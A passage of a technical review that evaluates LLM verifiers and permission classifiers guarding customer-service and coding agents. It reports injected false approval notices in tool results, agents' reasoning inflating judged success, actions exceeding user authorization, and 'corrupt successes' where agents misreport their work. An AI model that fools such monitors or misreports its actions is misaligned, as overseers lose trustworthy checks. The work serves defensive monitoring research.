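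Under its instructions, the verifier should not have passed either case, because no tool result confirmed the agent's claims. But the prompt contrasts tool results only with the customer's claims and does not mention the agent. That wording may have made the verifier more likely to accept the agent's statements, especially when they looked like finished work, such as a calculation.

Kang and colleagues close this gap in PolicyGuide's prompt by telling the verifier not to treat a fact as established merely because the agent stated it. The verifier may use a figure calculated from confirmed values, but if a decision depends on a calculation, it must work through the steps itself. No experiment has isolated the effect of this instruction, and PolicyGuide differs from PolicyGuard in many other ways.

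Even a careful calculation fails if one of the inputs is missing from the conversation. For PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues suggest requiring the verifier to cite the lookup results it relies on, or giving it a restricted read-only tool to check values itself.

### Requiring more than the policy does

The false blocks have more varied causes. One is that the verifier reads the policy too literally. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both agent and verifier, the customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The verifier blocked the change because the reply was not just the word "yes". The policy asks for an explicit "yes" so that the agent acts only with the customer's clear consent, and this reply gave that consent. The block contributed to the three lost trials described earlier.

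Another mistake is treating background information as a required step. In a second task with Gemini, the customer had already declined travel insurance, but the verifier told the agent to make a formal offer again, with the cost and benefits. The policy requires the agent to ask whether the customer wants insurance. It mentions the price but doesn't require the agent to state it. The agent succeeded in two of four trials with the verifier and in all four without it.

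This second block also looks like an error inherited from the checklist. In their separate audit, Kang and colleagues found checklist items that required disclosure of the price of insurance. The verifier still required this disclosure, even though it had the correct policy text and an instruction to treat the checklist only as a guide. Making the checklist advisory may still reduce such errors.

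Kang and colleagues added an instruction to PolicyGuide to address this problem. The verifier must apply exactly the conditions that the policy states for a tool and add none of its own. It also must not block a call because information is missing that only the call can produce. For instance, if the booking tool calculates a total, the verifier cannot require the agent to provide that total before using the tool.

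False blocks can also occur when the verifier treats missing evidence as proof that a step never happened. In one conversation that Im traced, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to a retail order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. An earlier lookup had returned the status, but the software cut the result off at 800 characters, and the status began at character 950.

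In Im's data, 59% of retail tool results were longer than that limit, against 28% of airline results. PolicyGuard's limit of 1,500 characters per message should cause fewer such errors but could still cause some. If the verifier could mark an item "cannot tell" when the software has shortened the relevant message, it would at least distinguish lost evidence from a skipped step. Old violations in the record can also cause false blocks, as "Reliability as the conversation grows longer" explains.

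### False claims of approval

The rule about tool results matters most when someone gives the agent false information. Kang and colleagues ran the 24 airline refusal tasks with three kinds of false claim. In one version, the customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request. In another, the customer claimed to have completed the required checks earlier. In the third, the researchers inserted a false notice of approval into the results of two lookup tools. GPT 5.4 was both agent and verifier, and the scores show the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials:

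| False claim | No verifier | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 100% |
| Supervisor's approval | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Checks already completed | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Approval notice in tool results | 66.7% | 91.7% |

PolicyGuard did better than the unguarded agent in every version, but each kind of false claim lowered its score. Each of the 24 tasks is worth about four points, so the differences between the three kinds of claim mean little. All the tasks also called for a refusal, so the test cannot show whether the verifier would have rejected a customer whose approval was real and recorded.

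According to Kang and colleagues, the verifier resists the customers' claims because it follows the rule that only tool results count. That rule offers no obvious protection against a false notice inside a tool result, because the verifier has instructions to trust tool results. In practice, a change reached the booking system in 2 of 96 trials with PolicyGuard and in 11 of 96 without it. The false notice did not directly cause either of the two changes that PolicyGuard let through. In one case, the verifier explicitly rejected the notice, and in the other it misjudged the customer's eligibility without mentioning the notice.

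This resistance may not extend to other wording. The prompt does not distinguish a structured field, such as a membership level, from free text in the same result. A safer design would let only designated fields establish a fact and treat any accompanying text as an unverified claim.

### When the policy has more than one reading

The errors described so far involve policies that have a correct reading. The customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm" had plainly consented, so the block was wrong. Some policies are ambiguous, so two verifiers can agree on every fact and still return opposite verdicts.

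*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such cases, using Amazon's public return policy. The policy requires most returned products to be in "original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase. In one task, a customer wants to return headphones after testing them for two hours. Two verifiers could read this conversation correctly and still disagree about the refund. One could block it because the customer has used the headphones, while the other could pass it because a short test is ordinary inspection and the headphones are as good as new.

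Ambiguity can also come from the structure of a rule. The policy lists several conditions for a returned item, including intact tags, hygiene seals and the original packaging, but does not make clear whether failing one rules out the return or only reduces the refund. Another clause tells customers not to combine items from different orders in one return but gives no consequence for doing so. A verifier can establish that the customer broke this rule and still be unable to determine whether the agent may issue the refund.

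The benchmark combines 40 such tasks with 10 simulated customer personalities, for a total of 400 scenarios. Borkakoty and colleagues tested four models as the agent, and each model chose an outcome such as a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a denial or a transfer to a human. All four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and all four chose different outcomes in 13.3%. Part of this variation was chance. Two runs of the same model on the same scenario agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. The simulated customer's replies also varied between runs.

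Three expert annotators also disagreed with one another. They read 10 of the tasks, without seeing any model's answer, and selected every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. They identified three to five plausible outcomes per task and disagreed about at least one outcome in 9 of the 10 tasks.

These figures show what happens when a case depends on an unclear rule, not how often ordinary return requests are ambiguous. Borkakoty and colleagues looked for unclear clauses, and they included 35 of the 40 tasks because a model had given different answers to them in a trial run.

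People also disagree about policies that benchmark designers wrote to have a single right answer. When Im and a second annotator judged whether agents had complied with the airline and retail policies, they agreed on 65% of the 120 conversations. They then met, settled on a narrower definition of compliance based on the final outcome, and judged again. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two careful readers differ this much, a verifier that disagrees with one person's label is not necessarily wrong.

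Models also differ in strictness. Borkakoty and colleagues had three models score the same 320 conversations for policy adherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral Medium 3.5 averaged 4.63, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2.6, though Mistral's ranking of the conversations was moderately similar to theirs. This difference may matter little when comparing agents, but a verifier has to turn its judgement into a pass or a block, so replacing one model with another at the same cut-off could reverse many verdicts.

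PolicyGuard's verifier can only block or pass a call, and neither verdict fits a case that depends on an unclear rule. Blocking signals to the agent that the request breaks the policy, while passing commits the organisation to a reading that nobody chose. A third verdict, "rule unclear", would be more accurate. When giving it, the verifier should quote the clause, set out the competing readings and state the facts it has established. The software would then hold the call until someone with the authority to interpret the policy decides.

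Two studies offer some support for this, although neither tested a verifier with a third verdict. Im recommends turning each clear clause into a check on specific events and separating out the clauses that are open to interpretation. In Borkakoty and colleagues' experiment, conversations that ended in a transfer to a human stayed among the best grounded in the policy, according to the model that scored them. Those that ended in refunds tended to drift further from the policy as they went on.

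The verifier should use this verdict only when the meaning of a rule is in doubt. If the verifier does not know whether the customer opened the box, the agent can ask. But if everyone agrees that the customer used the headphones for two hours, asking the customer more questions will not settle whether the headphones count as unused. A cautious verifier that does not distinguish missing facts from unclear rules could send every difficult case to a human.

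Each human decision can also become a clarification in the policy, so that the same question does not come up again. In Borkakoty and colleagues' test on 80 scenarios, clarifications improved every measure of the agents' performance on average. Fixed instructions on how to resolve each case worked less well because they sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the agent's own reasoning about the facts.

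## Reliability as the conversation grows longer

In the Seattle example, the customer's "yes" comes right before the booking call, so the verifier can hardly miss it. In a longer conversation, the evidence can be far from the call, or later messages can change what it means. Suppose the same customer also wants to cancel a trip to Denver. The reason for cancelling, which determines whether insurance covers the cancellation, may appear only in the first message. With two requests open, a "yes, go ahead" could refer to either. And after agreeing to the Seattle booking, the customer may ask, "Actually, is there anything later in the day?", which puts the consent in doubt without clearly withdrawing it.

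The conversation also preserves every mistake the agent has made, including those with no bearing on the pending call.

### Old violations that block new calls

The airline and retail policies allow the agent only one tool call per turn. Suppose that early in a retail conversation the agent looks up two orders in the same turn. This breaks the rule but changes no records. Twenty messages later, the agent proposes an exchange that the customer has properly confirmed. A verifier that compares the whole conversation with the whole policy may find the old breach and block the exchange. The agent cannot undo the earlier turn, so no remediation message can help, and the verifier may block every later change for the same reason.

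Kang and colleagues added a sentence to PolicyGuard's prompt to prevent this. The verifier must now apply the one-tool rule only to the turn that contains the pending call, and must not block that call because of breaches in earlier turns. The retail scores before and after the change, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, show the share of 114 tasks that succeeded in all four trials:

| Setup | Before | After |
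|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Verifier with policy text only | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Verifier with policy text and checklist | 0.360 | 0.605 |

With the checklist, the number of successful retail tasks rose from 41 to 69. Without any verifier it was 68, so the checklist removed a large loss but left the verifier with almost no net benefit.

An earlier version of the PolicyGuard paper attributed the loss to the verifier reading the retail checklist too literally, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the verifier did even worse without a checklist. In the PolicyGuide paper, Kang and colleagues identify the improved run by its "one-turn-scope fix", but the scores come from separate runs, and other differences may have contributed to the improvement. On a smaller set of 40 retail tasks, the original verifier showed no loss, with 23 successes against 20 for the unguarded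 agent.

The new sentence covers only one rule, and telling the verifier to ignore all past events would be a mistake. If the agent never checked the customer's identity, that requirement is still unmet, and a block gives the agent a chance to meet it. Retail agents may modify the items in an order only once, so an earlier modification is a good reason to block another. Developers have to decide for each rule whether a past event affects the pending call.

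The ideal verifier in Kang and colleagues' theorem on intervention coverage would reject everything the agent did after a missed violation, so the theorem does not help decide how to treat later calls. A more practical verifier would log the old violation for human review and block the pending call only if the violation is still relevant to that call.

### More judgements, more chances to fail

A judge has more chances to make a mistake in a longer conversation, even if each turn is no harder to judge. If it is right on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, it would get every turn right in 77% of five-turn conversations but only 42% of 17-turn ones.

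*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) tested models on 318 simulated customer-service conversations averaging 16.6 turns. For each agent turn, the model had to identify the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5 flagged between 78% and 84% of the violating turns, depending on the domain, and labelled about 92% of the compliant turns correctly. But it got every turn right in only 28% of the healthcare conversations, 30% of the insurance ones and 47% of the airline ones.

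The airline conversations were the shortest, averaging 14.9 turns, but the domains also differed in their rules and number of violations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Yang and colleagues searched for violations that a judge model had missed, so the benchmark is probably harder than ordinary monitoring.

PolicyGuide's frequent checks therefore give it more chances than PolicyGuard to correct the agent, but also more chances to misdirect it.

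### Experiments that vary the length

Other experiments test whether each judgement becomes less accurate as the text grows. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a test of seven models as monitors on generated agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Each transcript contained tool calls and their results, with the relevant information at the midpoint and other work after it. Two of the models were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones.

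Overall accuracy changed less with length. In the condition where the monitors did best, it was 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% at 16 turns. In a condition where the transcript held no information that could separate the two classes, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length, so a shorter transcript would not have helped.

Small models can lose accuracy at modest lengths. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on LongRewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses to a long text. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, was right 78.0% of the time at 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000 tokens and was 44.4% at 64,000, although the last figure is based on only nine items. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout.

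A year earlier, *LongRM* (2025) reported that most of the judging models it covers did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but all of them fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000, no better than guessing. GPT-5.6's steady score on this kind of task suggests that the drop depends on the model and is not an inevitable result of length.

Stronger models have also had trouble with much longer transcripts. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models missed the agents' dangerous actions more often as the transcripts grew. The models included GPT 5.4, which Kang and colleagues used as a verifier.

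Failing to find the evidence is only one possible cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers inserted unrelated essays between the evidence and the question, for total lengths of up to 30,000 tokens. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, became much less accurate even when they could retrieve all the evidence. These were older models answering questions, not judging compliance. A verifier that behaves similarly could quote the customer's "yes" correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

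In both this design and that of *The Oversight Gap*, the evidence moves further from the end as the text grows, so the results cannot separate the effect of distance from that of total length.

Few tests lengthen real customer-service conversations and measure how well a verifier detects violations. Most of the evidence comes from generated transcripts, long documents and padded text. Customer-service conversations are much shorter than the longest coding transcripts. Without a verifier, airline action tasks averaged 18 to 23 turns, counting both agent and customer turns. PolicyGuide's verifier read about 23,000 to 32,000 tokens per call, including the policy and the workflow graph. The results at 500,000 tokens may not apply to such conversations, but the decline in small models between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens could apply.

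### What each remedy can lose

Trimming the conversation is the simplest remedy. PolicyGuard's limit of 1,500 characters per message preserves the sequence of questions and answers but can cut off the end of a long lookup result, as happened with the order status in Im's study. Dropping the oldest messages instead would keep recent lookups intact but lose the reason for cancelling that the customer gave at the start.

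*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that models judging code were less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt was too long for them and had to be cut. The longer examples may also have been harder, so the missing text was not necessarily the only cause.

A full conversation can also exceed the verifier's input limit. *To Jev or Not to Jev* includes two judges with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the software rejected most of the longest items before those judges could read them. PolicyGuide lets the agent continue if a call to its verifier fails, so an overlong conversation could go unchecked. Holding the pending change until a person or another model has reviewed it would be safer.

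Another remedy is retrieval, in which a search system selects the policy passages that seem relevant and the verifier reads only those. How often the search finds the exact rule that governs a case can be a misleading measure of how well retrieval works. In a 2026 experiment on τ-bench, researchers used small Qwen2.5 models to classify agents' next steps under the policy. The top search result was the exact governing rule in only 7% of airline cases. Even so, the main classifier's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over the classes, was 0.58 with the top result and 0.60 with the correct rule, compared with 0.32 with a random wrong rule and 0.21 with no rule.

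The retrieved passages were evidently useful even when they were not the designated rule. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 ran from −0.23 to +0.21, so retrieval could still be considerably worse than supplying the designated rule. A search can also miss rules that appear elsewhere in the policy, such as the airline's requirement for an explicit "yes", which is among the general rules and not in the section on booking. When a policy is as short as the airline's, a capable verifier can read all of it.

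Searching the conversation is riskier than searching the policy. A search for consent would probably find "yes, go ahead", but it could miss "Actually, is there anything later in the day?", which contains no obvious word of consent or refusal.

Stored state gives the verifier a compact record to work from. PolicyGuide's record lists each open request's position in the workflow graph, the reservation or order concerned, the options already ruled out and the source of each confirmed value. The verifier doesn't have to reconstruct everything from the start, and the record should help it connect a "yes" to the right request.

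A mistake in the record can carry over to later turns. PolicyGuide's procedure also starts from the saved position and moves forward. If that position is already past the confirmation step when the customer asks about a later flight, the verifier has to detect that the old consent may no longer apply. It can do this because it still receives the conversation, but the published algorithm has no explicit step for reopening a condition the customer has already met.

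The evidence for stored state is encouraging but indirect. In the τ-bench experiment, a tuned 3-billion-parameter classifier scored 0.20 higher on macro-F1 with a compact structured state than with the raw transcript, when it also had the correct rule. Kang and colleagues' experiments do not isolate the effect of the saved state, because the version without a verifier also removed several other components and the version without the graph still carried some state forward.

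A verifier could also look up facts itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that only read an agent's work with judges that could also use tools to investigate it. The benchmark has 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the resulting files, databases or documents. Access to tools raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72.

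None of these tasks involved customer service, but the approach suits facts such as an order's status or a gift card's balance. A fresh read-only lookup gives the verifier the current value, even if the message containing it was trimmed or the value has changed since the agent last checked. Lookups cannot recover what the customer agreed to, so the verifier would still have to find and interpret the relevant messages.

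### A test of length

An organisation can measure the effect of length on its own verifier by keeping the violation fixed and adding harmless dialogue around it. The test needs saved conversations that stop just before a mutating call, and it could run as follows:

1. Prepare 100 pairs of conversations that end in the same call. In each pair, the call complies with the policy in one conversation and breaks it in the other, and the rest of the text is as similar as possible. ("Measuring the verifier's error on policy-sensitive turns" discusses paired cases in general.)
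2. Write harmless exchanges in the style of the real service, such as questions about seat sizes or airport parking. They must not contain new requests, consent or rule violations.
3. Add 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns of this material to both conversations in each pair.
4. Make one set with the extra turns before the decisive message and another with them between that message and the call. Both sets grow by the same amount, but only in the second does the evidence move further from the call.
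5. Run the verifier on every version with the same prompt and settings, and plot recall and the rate of false blocks against length.

The harmless filler text needs checking for content that could affect the test. In *The Oversight Gap*'s experiment, an automatic check caught two filler passages that happened to contain values used in the test. A stray "yes, that's fine" about airport parking could cause a similar problem here.

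The type of violation also affects the curves. If the customer never confirmed the booking, a verifier that loses track of the dialogue may still block the call because it finds no "yes". Recall would then look high at every length, even as false blocks rose on confirmed bookings. The test should therefore include cases where the customer agrees and later withdraws. A verifier that finds the early "yes" but misses the withdrawal will pass the call, which lowers recall. The compliant version of each case can replace the withdrawal with a harmless question.

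A separate set of compliant calls can test whether old violations cause the verifier to block later calls. Each conversation would have one version in which the agent broke policy near the start by making two lookups in a single turn, and another in which it made them in separate turns. If the verifier blocks the compliant call more often in the first version, the old violation is affecting its verdict.

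With 100 violating cases, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same conversations at every length makes smaller changes easier to detect, because the difficulty of each case stays constant. One run of the design above needs 1,800 verdicts, which should be affordable. Kang and colleagues' figures for GPT 5.4 imply about one cent per check on ordinary airline conversations, though the longer versions would cost more. Rerunning the same conversations with trimming, retrieval, stored state or lookups would then show whether each remedy reduces the errors, and whether those that improve recall also add false blocks.

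## How independent the verifier is of the agent it judges

A verifier can lose track of a long conversation independently of the agent. It can also repeat the agent's mistake, in which case its check adds nothing. For example, if the agent takes a user's "sounds good" about a seat as consent to the whole booking, a verifier with the same tendency will approve the booking call.

The verifier and the agent can make the same mistakes if they run on the same model, because both may misread the same policy clause. They can also share a context, as when a model judges a tool call in the same conversation where it proposed the call. The verifier may also believe the agent's own account of what it did.

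### What shared errors cost

Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 100 of the 1,000 turns where it applies, and the verifier missed 10% of violations in tests. The verifier would miss 10 of this agent's violations if it detected them as well as it did in tests, but 50 if it missed half of them because it tends to make the same errors as the agent.

A moderate overlap is enough to produce the worse result. If 44 of the 100 violations come from a misreading that the verifier shares, it misses all 44 and 10% of the other 56, or about 50 in total.

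The test result of 10% would not reveal this if people or other models had written the test violations, so the test has to include violations that this agent committed.

### The agent as its own checker

Kang and colleagues tested whether PolicyGuard needs a separate verifier at all. In one version, the software returned each pending change to the agent, which reviewed it using the same policy and checklist that the verifier would have received. In another, a smaller model, GPT 5.4 mini, served as the verifier. The agent was always GPT 5.4, and the scores show the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials:

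| Who reviews the pending call | All 50 tasks | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| The agent itself | 50% | 83.3% | 19.2% |
| Separate call to GPT 5.4 mini | 52% | 91.7% | 15.4% |
| Separate call to GPT 5.4 | 58% | 100% | 19.2% |

Self-checking gained 4 points and a separate call to the same model gained 12, a difference of four refusal tasks. Kang and colleagues tested only one vendor's models and one wording of the self-check, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The separate verifier also had a narrower job and could stop the agent's call, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

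The smaller verifier raised the score by 6 points, and each trial cost about 13% less than with the full-size one. The median wait for a passed check fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds. But the small model depended on the checklist. With only the policy text, the score fell to 44%, slightly lower than with no verifier.

Even a weak model can be useful as its own verifier. With GPT 5.4 mini as both agent and verifier, the score rose from 20% to 36%, probably because a weaker agent leaves more violations to find. (A study in "How feedback enters the agent's context and changes what it does" also uses one small model in every role.) None of these experiments paired an agent with a verifier from another vendor, so they provide little evidence of how much a different model would add.

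### Leniency towards one's own actions

Models tend to judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models by changing only where the action appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and the model rated it there. In the other versions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it or in the following turn.

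In one test, a model rated patches, which are proposed fixes to software. The ratings' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch came from the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. The leniency raised the ratings of failing patches most. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

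The loss largely disappeared when a model rated another model's patches in the same format. For instance, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches. A developer who tests a self-check on saved transcripts from other models will therefore overestimate how well it works.

Explicitly stating who wrote the patch made little difference to the average ratings, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that explicit labels can bias judges in either direction, so it seems safest to leave them out.

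As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the transcript and the action into a new context, which PolicyGuard's separate call already does. Their finding may explain part of the gap between self-checking and separate checking, but how much is unknown because their tasks were short and did not involve customer-service policies.

### Whether a different model helps

A model in a new context still has the same knowledge and tends to read a rule the same way. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges that marked individual criteria as met or not met, much as PolicyGuard's verifier marks its checklist. For each judge, the paper compared how often it passed a failed criterion in its own output with how often it did so in unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no difference.

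On programming tasks, where unit tests supplied the right answers, the ratio was reliably above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were much smaller, and only two were statistically significant.

Some of this may come from a shared blind spot rather than favouritism. A model that missed a bug while writing code may also miss it while judging that code. Either cause leads a verifier to pass work it should fail.

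Not every study finds the bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two models graded answers against a rubric, and each gave the other's answers slightly higher average scores than its own. The test included only one model per family. Similar averages also don't rule out extra false passes on wrong answers.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared pairings of solver and verifier models, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model solves 70% of problems and 85% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

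Verification helped least when a model checked itself and usually helped most when the verifier came from another model family. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions more closely resembled those of the model it was checking. The strongest families in the study gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models.

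A different verifier can also be a stronger one, which makes the benefit of independence hard to isolate. *PROVE* (2026) tested verification of answers to questions about medical images. Checks by a different model reached an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.726 for self-checks. The outside verifier was GPT-5.4, which reached 0.801 when it checked its own answers. The other three models reached only about 0.65 when they checked theirs, so much of their improvement with an outside verifier may have come from GPT-5.4's greater ability.

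### Errors that different models share

A verifier from another company is not fully independent of the agent it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

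Adding more verifiers does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of k is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

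People disagreed to a medium or high degree on two-thirds of Kohli's items, so judges' errors on clear policy rules may be less correlated. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges of chatbot answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on tests about written rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

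In these studies, judges voted on questions, whereas a verifier checks a call an agent has already proposed. The results still suggest that a panel of models is a poor substitute for a different kind of check, such as a program that counts the passengers or looks up a gift card's balance.

### Withholding the agent's explanations

The verifier's independence also depends on what it reads. An agent's explanation may point to a fact the verifier would otherwise overlook, such as a reason for cancelling that the customer gave 30 messages earlier. But the explanation may also lead the verifier to accept a wrong decision. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's stated reasoning can raise its judged success rate about 20 points above its true one.

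Developers of coding agents face the same choice when they build permission classifiers, models that decide whether an agent may run a command without asking the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

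Anthropic also tried restoring the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

The chosen version also has a drawback. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a lookup or invented it.

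On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorization. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

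*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because some file edits never reached the classifier.

OpenAI shows more to the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, but rarely does.

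*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The paper's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes. It approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work without approval. Testers who attacked the system still misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

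The test sets differ, so these figures don't show which company made the better choice. Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison, in which planted instructions never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode but succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. That comparison doesn't settle the question either. The latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without the classifier, so the result provides little evidence about what a classifier should read.

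A verifier can get more context without relying on the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company gave the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, largely because of this change.

In customer service, removing all the agent's messages would go too far, because a customer's "yes" means little without the summary it answers. But the false passes on the gift card and the nonexistent flight show the risk of taking those messages as fact. A verifier could treat each part of the record differently:

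| Part of the record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages | Requests, choices and consent | Membership, eligibility or earlier approval |
| Agent's messages to the customer | What the agent asked, offered and disclosed | Balances, prices or availability |
| Structured fields in tool results | Facts in the organisation's records | The customer's consent |
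| Agent's private reasoning | Where to look for evidence | That the call complies |

The software could ask the agent only for the numbers of the messages and lookups that support its call, so that the verifier can use the agent's private reasoning without being persuaded by it. The verifier would read those passages in the full conversation but never see the agent's argument. It would still have to search the rest of the conversation for evidence against the call, because the agent might leave out a message in which the customer withdrew consent.

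## Measuring the verifier's error on policy-sensitive turns

Measuring a verifier's error rate on turns such as a customer withdrawing consent requires collecting many such turns, deciding for each whether the agent's next step complied with the policy, and comparing those labels with the verifier's verdicts. This is slow, so some published figures are based instead on labels that describe the whole task or the final database.

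### Labels inherited from the task

Kang and colleagues counted PolicyGuard's verdicts on every change that the agents proposed in the airline tasks. They treated every proposed change in a refusal task as a violation and every proposed change in an action task as compliant. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the counts were:

| | Refusal tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 14 | 95 |
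| Passed | 0 | 138 |

Read literally, the table shows that the verifier caught every violation but that 95 of its 109 blocks (87%) were false. Kang and colleagues warn against this reading, because the labels don't establish whether any particular call was valid. In an action task, which calls for a change, the agent can still propose the change too early. If it tries to book before asking for a "yes" and the verifier stops it, the block is correct, but the table counts it as false.

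The passes have the same problem. In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues found that the agent had skipped at least one required lookup before 29.1% of the changes that went through on action tasks, yet the table counts every pass on an action task as correct.

The division into refusal and action tasks can also change. In their paper on PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues count 88 refusal tasks among the 114 in telecom. In their later paper on PolicyGuide, they count 43 among the same 114. The unguarded agent succeeded in all four trials on 22 tasks in both papers, but the breakdown is very different:

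| Classification | Refusal tasks passed | Action tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard paper | 8 of 88 (9%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| PolicyGuide paper | 19 of 43 (44%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

The agent seems far better at acting than at refusing under the first classification, but the second reverses this result. These tasks may be hard to classify because they include repairs on the customer's own phone, which change none of the company's records. Any error count that takes its labels from the classification would likewise change with the classification used.

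### What the final database hides

A correct final database is no better as a label for a turn, because it can hide a skipped confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how often successful runs contain problems of this sort. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged each conversation on six points:

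- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had really done what it said it had done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's direct questions

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reached the right outcome but failed at least one of these checks. Corrupt successes made up about 27% of GPT-5's successes in both domains and 78% of Mistral's in the airline domain. Requiring a clean run in all four trials cut GPT-5's retail score from 0.58 to 0.24.

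The researchers measured the judge's precision by reading all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes. They confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of these, depending on the agent. They did not review the successes that the judge had cleared, so they could not estimate how many corrupt ones it missed.

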